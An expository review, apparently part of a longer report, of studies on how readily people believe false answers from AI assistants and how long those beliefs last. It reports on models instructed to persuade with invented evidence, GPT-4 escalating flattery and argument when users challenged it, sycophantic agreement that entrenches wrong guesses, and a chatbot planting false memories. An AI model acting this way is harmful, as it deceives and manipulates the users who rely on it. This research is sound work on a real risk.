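The chance figures come from participants' stated confidence. Someone with no confidence in either answer would switch half the time, and someone who was certain would never switch. Experiments 1 and 2 ended on a question the participant was unsure about, which is why so many people switched. Experiment 3 ended on the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%.

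In Experiment 3, even the "helpful" assistant argued for a false answer in the last conversation. When participants had seen it proved right four times, 67% of them gave up a correct answer that they had been nearly sure of. The unhelpful assistant, proved wrong four times, persuaded only 21%. Without feedback, participants had little basis for judging the assistants, and the unhelpful one persuaded 48%, while the helpful one persuaded 38%. That difference is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that a bad record makes an assistant more convincing. But the result does suggest that people who never learn the right answers may not become warier of an assistant that keeps misleading them.

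The 48% comes from models that Jones and colleagues instructed to persuade as effectively as possible and permitted to give false information, so it does not estimate how often people believe an assistant's accidental errors. The researchers also chose hard questions, on which a separate group of 90 students averaged 47%, no better than guessing. Participants earned nothing for being right, and their beliefs were measured immediately. An assistant that has made an accidental error might also back down when a user objects, but these models rarely did.

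Another part of Experiment 3 is more useful for estimating u. Some participants had no conversation and saw only one message in which the "LLM Assistant" named an answer as correct. Without feedback, 19% switched to the false answer if the assistant had been right before, and 16% if it had been wrong. Subtracting the 3% expected by chance leaves 13 to 16 points, which is close to the effect of ChatGPT's wrong fact-checks. However, the 3% comes from a calculation, not a control group, and people asked the same question twice may change their minds more often than their stated confidence implies.

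Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones and gave feedback after every answer. Its 386 participants were American adults, some of whom played the adviser. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with a human in 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser argued for what the participant already thought, so they measure agreement rather than persuasion. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the AI persuaded 83% of participants and humans persuaded 50%. In the final conversation, when the adviser's answer was false, the AI persuaded 63% and humans 33%.

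The human advisers were other participants, who often had to defend answers they knew little about, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The result does not show that people would trust a chatbot over a doctor or a tax accountant.

### What prior knowledge protects against

Knowing the right answer only partly protects people from being persuaded of a false one. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that an AI arguing for a false answer would persuade 82% of people who were right and 50% confident, and 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not detectably harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire measuring that trait.

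Feeling familiar with a topic can even be harmful. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. When the chatbot was wrong, people who said they knew the topic were less likely to choose the correct answer. People who thought the question was hard for a chatbot did better in these cases, but their suspicion also made them reject the chatbot's correct answers.

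*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) measured belief more finely, as a probability. In each of 160 rounds, 377 Americans looked at a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then received an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, people moved an average of 7 percentage points toward the AI's prediction. They moved furthest when the prediction contradicted a strong opinion and hardly at all when it confirmed one.

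This is compatible with Jones and colleagues' finding that confident people are harder to persuade, because one experiment measured how far people's confidence moved and the other measured whether they switched answers. Someone who goes from 98% sure to 70% sure has moved a long way but still holds the original belief, while someone who goes from 52% to 48% has changed sides with a much smaller shift. Jones and colleagues found both patterns. After four helpful conversations with feedback, confidence shifted by an average of 61 points among people who had been nearly sure and 48 points among people who had been unsure, but fewer of the confident people switched answers.

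The 7-point average suggests that a verdict alone has a modest effect when people can look at the evidence themselves. It is not an estimate of u, because it covers both right and wrong recommendations, including many that agreed with what people already thought.

### How people react to errors they notice

Feedback makes people less likely to accept answers from an assistant that is often wrong. In Experiment 3, it cut the unhelpful assistant's success from 48% to 21%. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a similar result from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people. Participants who earned a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether they were right rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others. Because they received both money and feedback, the result does not show how much each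 contributed.

Money alone had a smaller effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. In Study 3, it raised correct answers among people with AI from 11% to 16% and reduced the number of questions on which they consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. They still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without AI who faced the same stakes.

When an assistant is seldom wrong, feedback can instead make people more likely to believe its false answers. The helpful assistant in Experiment 3 persuaded 67% of participants of a falsehood when they knew its record and 38% when they did not. Trusting a reliable source is sensible, so u may rise as the error rate p falls. Suppose a developer cuts p from 5% to 1%, and users' growing trust raises u from 0.2 to 0.4. The number of new false beliefs per answer then falls by 60%, whereas it would fall by 80% if u stayed at 0.2.

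People may also react less to errors than they should. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for a chance to use the tool, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. Someone who expected the same success rates and cared only about average winnings would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The average bid was therefore 6 cents lower after five failures than after one, compared with 20 cents lower for that person.

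Some of that gap may reflect participants' doubts that they could write good instructions for the tool, which would keep bids low however well it performed. Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to damage trust more than failures on hard ones, but the average bids were $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not belief in its answers, but it gives little reason to think that an occasional obvious mistake will make users more cautious.

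### How often people check

Most estimates of how often people check AI answers rely on what people say they do, but Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages participants opened. Participants opened no outside page for 36% to 38% of the answers, depending on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a page other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 never did. There was no detectable difference in how often participants checked right and wrong answers. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere.

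Ordinary users almost certainly check less than the participants did, since the participants had agreed to install tracking software, earned a small reward for each correct answer and had a search button next to the chatbot. Even so, links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened. People rarely click the links in Google's summaries either, according to the Pew figures cited earlier.

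Checking didn't always help. Visiting more non-AI pages did not predict a correct answer. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted more of them than usual, so the difference may lie in the people rather than the checking. The choice of questions may explain part of this. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and for the chatbot's wrong answer they used the most common misleading answer in the search results, so a quick search could easily have confirmed the mistake. Checking should work better for ordinary errors, such as a wrong opening time.

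A simple adjustment shows how much checking could reduce uptake. If people check a share v of false answers, and a share d of those checks reveals the error, then:

Uptake after checking = u × (1 − v × d)

If people checked 63% of answers, roughly as in this experiment, and half of the checks on false answers caught the error, people would believe about a third fewer false answers. If they checked 10% at the same success rate, they would believe 5% fewer.

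### Warnings, sources and expressed uncertainty

Many assistants carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. The evidence that such notices work is weak and mixed, according to a review in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a study of chatbots that companies, hospitals and employers offer in their own names. Kıyak and colleagues, for example, found that showing medical students the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far they followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues found that measures drawing attention to the source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements.

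Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which other researchers often treat as the same thing. The distinction helps explain why warnings work less well than hoped. A notice under every answer may create some doubt, but people can't use it to decide which answer to check. Cabrera and colleagues had more success describing where the AI tended to fail, which helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

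In the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people also relied less on wrong answers when the answers contained links to sources or visible inconsistencies. Explanations could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* likewise found that people judged more answers correct when they could read the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterward. This is probably because readers can check an answer against a source, while an explanation makes the answer feel complete. But a link can help in this way only if someone opens it and the page is relevant. More than half of the correct AI Overviews in Oumi's February test linked to pages that did not fully support them.

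Saying that it is unsure should make an assistant's false answers less likely to be believed, but the effect depends on the wording and context. When ChatGPT said it was unsure about a false headline, belief in that headline was 9 points higher than in the control group. Readers may have taken "unsure" to mean that the story could well be true. The result rests on only two headlines, and the confidence interval runs from about 2 to 16 points, so it is weak evidence about expressions of doubt in general. Blanchard and colleagues cite more encouraging work in which matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy, though this can't help when the model has high confidence in a wrong answer.

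Most of this evidence comes from simulated tasks, because studies of people using an organization's own chatbot are rare. A familiar brand might make users less careful, but researchers have hardly tested this. In the Air Canada case described earlier, the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the customer still relied on the chatbot.

### A range for u

For a plausible factual error that a person has read, a defensible range for u is 0.1 to 0.5. Where u falls in that range depends on the reader's situation.

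| Reader's position | Evidence | Reasonable u |
|---|---|---|
| Already has a view, and the assistant only states the falsehood | 13 points in DeVerna and colleagues; 13 to 16 points for single messages in Jones and colleagues | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Could work out the answer with some effort | 15 points in Shaw and Nave, perhaps nearly 30 among those who consulted the chatbot | 0.15 to 0.3 |
| Knows little about the subject and does not check | 28 to 47 points in Marcoccia and colleagues | 0.3 to 0.5 |

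People usually ask assistants about things they don't know, which suggests a figure in the upper half of the range. But they also care more about their own tax return than about the color of a film costume, and may take more trouble over it, which suggests the lower half. Based on judgment rather than measurement, 0.3 is a reasonable compromise.

The range assumes that nothing nearby contradicts the answer. Uptake is probably close to zero when the falsehood conflicts with something the reader knows for certain, or when a correction appears directly below it. Uptake can exceed 0.5 when a model argues at length for a falsehood. In Experiment 4, the AI persuaded 63% of people, while only about 5% would have switched by chance. The range also describes belief within minutes of reading, mostly among students and paid volunteers with little at stake. If N counts every answer that appears on a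 screen, u must be multiplied by the share of answers that people read.

The earlier rough calculation for AI Overviews used an uptake of 0.2 and gave 1.4 million new false beliefs an hour. With the other assumptions unchanged, the range of 0.1 to 0.5 gives between 0.7 million and 3.6 million an hour.

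## Why some false answers persuade more than others

Uptake varies between false answers, so using a single average for u can give the wrong total even when the average is correct. Suppose 90% of an assistant's answers are on familiar subjects, where it is rarely wrong and readers know enough to doubt a mistake. The other 10% are on obscure subjects, where it is wrong more often and readers believe more of what it tells them.

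| | Familiar subjects | Obscure subjects | Average over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 90% | 10% | |
| Error rate (p) | 0.5% | 5% | 0.95% |
| Uptake (u) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Share of all answers that are of this kind and create a false belief | 0.09% | 0.30% | |

Multiplying the two averages predicts that 0.23% of answers create a false belief. The true figure, from adding the two columns, is 0.39%. Over a billion answers, the shortcut would miss about 1.6 million false beliefs. The general rule is:

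Average of (p × u) = average p × average u + covariance of p and u

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive here because the assistant errs most where readers are easiest to convince. If the two uptakes were swapped, the covariance would be negative, and the shortcut would give 0.53% when the true figure was 0.37%.

Researchers could avoid the problem by measuring uptake on a random sample of the false answers people receive. In the example, just over half of these answers are on obscure subjects, so their average uptake is 0.41, and 0.95% × 0.41 gives the correct total. In practice, experimenters choose their own falsehoods, so anyone using their results has to ask whether the features that make an answer convincing also tend to accompany errors.

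### The number of claims

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for up to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

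The models used one of eight approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. Facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the approaches, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

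Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the same idea by slowing a model down. At full speed it wrote about 294 words per message and was 4.1 points more persuasive than elite debaters whom the researchers had coached against it. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead disappeared.

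The limit changed length, speed and content together, so it doesn't prove that the claims made the difference. But participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was. The number of claims was also more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. It is less clear why claims matter. Each claim may persuade people a little more, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

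A reply with more claims is also more likely to contain a false one, as the earlier calculation showed. So p and u could rise together even if the model's error rate per claim stayed the same. But these experiments measured belief in the conclusion, and someone who finds a long reply convincing may not remember, let alone believe, every false detail in it.

### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

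In the 2025 experiments, the models' claims also became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The checking model rated 81% of the claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to rely on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other approaches to persuasion.

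The table shows how four other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points. The second and third rows are for models whose weights anyone can download.

| Change | Persuasion | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Having a second model pick the reply likely to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
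| Training a model further on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling a model that was already using facts and evidence to invent some | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The combination of settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average condition produced 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 in the average condition.

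The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that falsehoods persuade better than facts. Telling the model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of prompting a model for more facts, because it probably runs out of true ones and adds false ones. The third row shows that the trade-off between accuracy and persuasion is not inevitable, since extra training improved accuracy without reducing persuasion.

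The first row is the most relevant to ordinary assistants because the difference came from OpenAI's own training, not from the researchers' attempts to build a better persuader. But both versions were following instructions to persuade, so the result doesn't show that the newer one's error rate was 12.5 points higher on everyday questions.

Participants in the 2026 experiments showed little sign of noticing the inaccuracies. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

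### Detail and tone

An ordinary answer is usually shorter than these conversations and doesn't argue for a position. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested short answers of this kind on 304 Americans. Participants judged factual claims and opinions, read an AI response, and judged them again. Some responses were detailed, with at least two sources, two facts and two statistics, and others were brief, with one source and one fact. Both kinds came in three tones: hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain, and emphatic ("undoubtedly").

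Detailed responses made people more likely to move toward the AI's position and to change sides altogether. On average, people moved 10.6 points toward the AI's position after a hedged response, 13.2 after an emphatic one and 15.6 after a plain one. Plain responses also made people significantly more likely to change sides than hedged ones did, but emphatic responses didn't.

The model used the plain tone by default. An assistant can therefore be convincing without insisting that it is right, and adding "undoubtedly" may even make readers suspicious. Assistants could considerably reduce false beliefs by hedging mainly when they are likely to be wrong, because u would then be lowest where p is highest. Hedging every answer would also reduce belief in the correct ones.

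The AI was always right in the factual part of this experiment, so the results do not measure how often people believe falsehoods. They probably apply to false answers on subjects where readers can't tell true answers from false ones, but Wu and colleagues did not test that.

Another experiment seems to show that emphatic language does help persuade people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for success. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and people complied more with persuaders who used them. Liu and colleagues caution that these words may be proxies for other features of the text. Their caution looks justified, since the AI in the 2026 debating experiments used fewer such words than its human opponents and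 still won. Of the three teams, only Wu and colleagues varied tone while keeping the content the same, so their result deserves the most weight.

### Conversation and challenges

People can question an assistant's answer, and conversation seems to make both true and false answers more convincing. In the 2025 political experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared single messages with longer conversations on questions with right answers.

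A user who checks an answer by asking "are you sure?" may get a more persuasive defense of it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 staff at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers, who included Kate Kellogg of MIT, logged 4,339 prompts. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics that supported it. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be open, but kept its conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of claims to expertise, logical arguments and friendly language.

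This study is more relevant to everyday use than most of the others because nobody had told GPT-4 to persuade. But Walsh's account describes what the model wrote and doesn't measure whether the consultants believed it. One of the researchers suggests that users are either persuaded or worn down, and a consultant who stops arguing and then checks the figures elsewhere has no false belief. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

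In tests, other models have shown the opposite fault, abandoning correct answers when users object. The type of objection may explain the difference, since proposing a rival answer gives the model something to agree with, while asking for reasons prompts it to give more of them. The user cannot tell from either response whether the first answer was right, so challenging the model is a poor substitute for checking an outside source.

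### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Of the tactics that Jones and colleagues identified in their persuasive conversations, flattery was most closely associated with success. This correlation doesn't show that flattery caused the success, because it may be easier for a model to flatter someone who is already starting to agree.

Agreement can also strengthen a false belief without any false statements. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, demonstrated this with a number puzzle. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence and received another sequence from an AI.

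Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might receive 8-10-12. The example is accurate, but it fits both the guess and the real rule. Suppose that within some range 10 sequences fit the guess and 100 fit the real rule, and that the person starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the person takes 8-10-12 as a random example, its probability is 1 in 10 under the guess and 1 in 100 under the real rule. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives:

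Probability that the guess is right = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.01) = 91%

The reasoning is sound but starts from a false assumption, because the AI chose the example to match the guess. A second matching example would raise the probability to 99%. A sequence such as 2-8-14 would have ruled the guess out.

| Sequences from the AI | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
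| Chosen to match the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

GPT-5.1 with no instruction to agree did about as much damage as a version told to confirm people's guesses. The puzzle was abstract and had no stakes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to questions about health or politics. But the harm formula misses this kind of effect. It uses an error rate, which counts false statements, while these participants became more confident in a wrong answer because of accurate ones.

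Sycophancy also produces ordinary errors. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini on factual questions while a simulated user kept arguing for another answer. A version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

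Sycophantic errors occur mostly when the user already leans toward the falsehood, and someone who would have believed it anyway adds nothing to u. Sycophancy can therefore raise p most where u, as defined here, is low, in which case multiplying the average p by the average u would give too high a figure. That figure would still leave out the harm of making a mistaken person more certain.

Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions and another 198 use one for feedback on their writing. People rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The openly sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one, so developers may gain little popularity by making models more agreeable than they already are. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their policy opinions, but only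 about 50 people discussed policy with each version, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The policy questions also had no correct answers, so there was no way to tell whether a changed opinion was more accurate.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

Some researchers expect true answers to persuade better than false ones, because more and better evidence supports them and people can recognize strong arguments. Others expect true answers to have no advantage, or false ones to persuade better, because a persuader who is free to invent evidence can always produce the most compelling argument. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested these views with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against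 it. A fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale. The first three rows come from separate experiments and the last three from a fourth, in which the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
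| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

When the models were free to lie, the truth had no consistent advantage on average. Models that lied more were not more persuasive either. Claude's claims were false about half as often as Grok's or Gemini's, yet it persuaded people at least as much. In the first experiment, participants even rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it.

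The third row shows how much the results depend on the model. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its success against them almost unchanged. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, it was still only 64% as effective as the standard version. GPT-5.2, with no instruction to be accurate, promoted the theories in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

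Accuracy gives only partial protection against false beliefs. GPT-4o could still raise belief in the conspiracy theory by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief rose by 11.5 points. Checking each claim separately would reveal few errors in these conversations.

Arguing for the truth worked better on two other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, arguing against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favor by 24 points, while arguing for it raised that share by less than 9 points with every model. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. This affects how far false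 beliefs spread, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who hold them.

In Liu and colleagues' quiz, 888 people answered two-choice questions for money, some alone and others with a persuader who argued for the right answer about half the time. When Claude was the persuader, people chose the answer it argued for 89% of the time if that answer was right and 46% if it was wrong. This gap overstates how much more persuasive the right answers were, because people working alone already chose the right answer 70% of the time.

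| | Accuracy | Change from working alone | Change as a share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | | |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points | 41% |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points | 22% |

Measured in percentage points, Claude's wrong answers did slightly more harm than its right answers did good. Measured as a share of the maximum possible change, its right answers had nearly twice the effect of its wrong ones. Both descriptions are accurate, and some of the dispute over a truth advantage is about which one to use. The harm formula needs the change in percentage points because u is an average over everyone who receives a false answer, including those who know better. So on this quiz, the truth advantage in the last column would not lower u below 0.15.

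As the quiz went on, Claude's success with wrong answers also fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers showed no significant decline. After people had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its advice less often on later questions. People who knew enough to catch some of the lies apparently became warier. This probably explains why the students in the experiments described earlier, who faced much harder questions without feedback, showed no such caution. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the truth had an advantage only among people who were already very confident.

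These results suggest that readers have little general ability to sense that a claim is false. True claims have an advantage when the reader already knows something about the subject, when errors are discovered, or when the model refuses to argue for false ones.

### From persuasion experiments to ordinary errors

None of the experiments in this section measures what happens when an assistant makes an honest mistake, as the table shows.

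| Study | Told the model to persuade? | Was the AI's answer false? | Measured a change in belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Yes | Political opinions, with some false claims | Yes |
| Costello and colleagues | Yes | Usually, when arguing for a theory | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | About half the time | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | No | Never on factual questions | Yes |
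| Batista and Griffiths | No, in the default condition | No | Yes |
| The study of Boston Consulting Group staff | No | Sometimes | No |

A study of ordinary errors would need "no", "yes" and "yes" across its row of the table. The film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues fit that pattern, but they did not vary the detail or tone of the answers. The persuasion experiments still help identify which features to worry about and show what a company or a malicious user could achieve by instructing a model to mislead. They can't provide a value of u for an error such as a wrong tax deadline. A model told to persuade presents evidence for a chosen position, whereas an accidental error may be one sentence in an otherwise accurate reply. The error could be less convincing because it has less support, or more convincing because everything around it is true.

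Models and people tend to be ignorant of the same things, which is the best reason to expect p and u to rise together in ordinary use. Both are usually right about the capital of France, but on a minor film's costumes or an obscure local rule, the model errs more often and the reader knows less to check it against. Longer answers probably strengthen the link because they contain more claims, while sycophantic errors and well-placed hedging weaken it. On balance the correlation is probably positive, so multiplying the average p by the average u would give too low a figure, but nobody has measured the correlation in real conversations.

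The link between error rate and false beliefs can also change as developers improve their models. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors, of which 60 are easy to notice and have an uptake of 0.1, and 40 are convincing and have an uptake of 0.5. These create 26 false beliefs. If the developer uses complaints to eliminate 50 of the noticeable errors, the error rate falls by half, but the number of false beliefs falls by only 19%, to 21. Average uptake has risen from 0.26 to 0.42, so anyone who combined the new error rate with the old uptake would predict only 13 false beliefs.

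## How false beliefs last, accumulate and become shared

The uptake estimates so far describe what people believe within minutes of reading an answer. A false belief that lasts for years can do more damage than one forgotten by evening because it can affect more decisions. The harm formula counts duration as part of severity (s). Researchers have seldom tracked beliefs produced by an assistant's factual errors for more than a day, so much of the evidence on duration comes from older work on memory and misinformation.

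### False memories from chatbot conversations

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery. An AI "police chatbot" then asked some of them 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a camera near where the robbers left their car, although they had arrived on foot. The researchers had told the chatbot to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them. Other groups got the same questions from a survey or from a scripted chatbot that gave no feedback, and a control group got no misleading questions. Everyone took a memory test that day and again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

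| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false memories in the last group did not appear to fade. But the chatbot's effect, measured against the control group, fell from about 26 percentage points to 16, because people in the control group formed more false memories without it. The test questions may have suggested the details to them. False beliefs can therefore last while the share due to the assistant shrinks.

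The chatbot in this experiment misled people by design, as did the one in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), although the task in that study was closer to everyday use. The 180 participants read an article, and some then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. When the AI mixed in false points, people who had chatted with it falsely remembered more of them than people who had read the summary. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the summary's effect was too small to distinguish from chance, but with only 36 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. People who talked to the misleading chatbot were also the least confident in their memories. The researchers tested participants immediately and asked what the article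 had said, not what was true.

### Repetition

People tend to judge a statement truer when they have met it before, even without a new reason to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *That’s just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues in which people rated the validity of statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, they rated a mixture of old and new statements and found the old ones more valid, whether or not they were true. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

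Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for signs that weak results had gone unpublished, they estimated that repeating a statement raises its perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. If half of people would call a statement true when it is new, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 64%, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve. Most experiments use statements that people can't judge from knowledge, but Bowes and Fazio (2026) note in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* that the effect also appears for statements that contradict what people know.

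The illusory truth effect can last for weeks. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) analyzed 567 people and found the effect in tests given immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw the statements. The effect also grows with repetition, at least up to the 27 exposures tested in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021).

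An assistant's mistake can reach the same person several times, for instance when they ask again or read a colleague's AI-written memo. Changes in wording probably do little to weaken the effect of this repetition. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, reworded statements with the same meaning had at least as large an effect as exact repetitions, though only 16 of the 366 estimates involved rewording.

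Whether people judge a claim's truth when they first read it seems to matter more. The effect of repetition was only 0.10 among people who judged whether a statement was true when they first saw it, compared with 0.47 among people who only read it. Repetition may therefore add more credibility to an incidental error than to an error in the sentence the reader was looking for. The benefit of judging seems to disappear after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, but telling people that a particular statement was false made it seem less true than a new one.

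### What remains after a correction

A false claim can keep shaping people's reasoning after they have read a correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read that a waterworks closed because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and then read that no evidence incriminated the company. Many still think the company should take responsibility. One explanation is that rejecting the false cause would leave the event unexplained, so people keep it until they have another cause to replace it.

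Misinformation usually has only a small influence on people's judgments after it is corrected. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. It found a correlation of 0.05 in size between reading the misinformation and judgments made after the correction, which is about 0.25% of the variation in those judgments. A later meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín concluded that corrections of science misinformation did not work on average, but *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) showed that this result came from wrongly pooling two different kinds of effect.

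Errors by assistants may be harder to correct than these averages suggest. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the falsehood came from a credible source, when people had encountered it repeatedly and when the correction came late. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports an experiment with 435 people in which a source's credibility mattered only if people knew about it before they read the claim. People who consult an assistant know the source in advance, so if they trust it, any false beliefs they form may be harder to correct.

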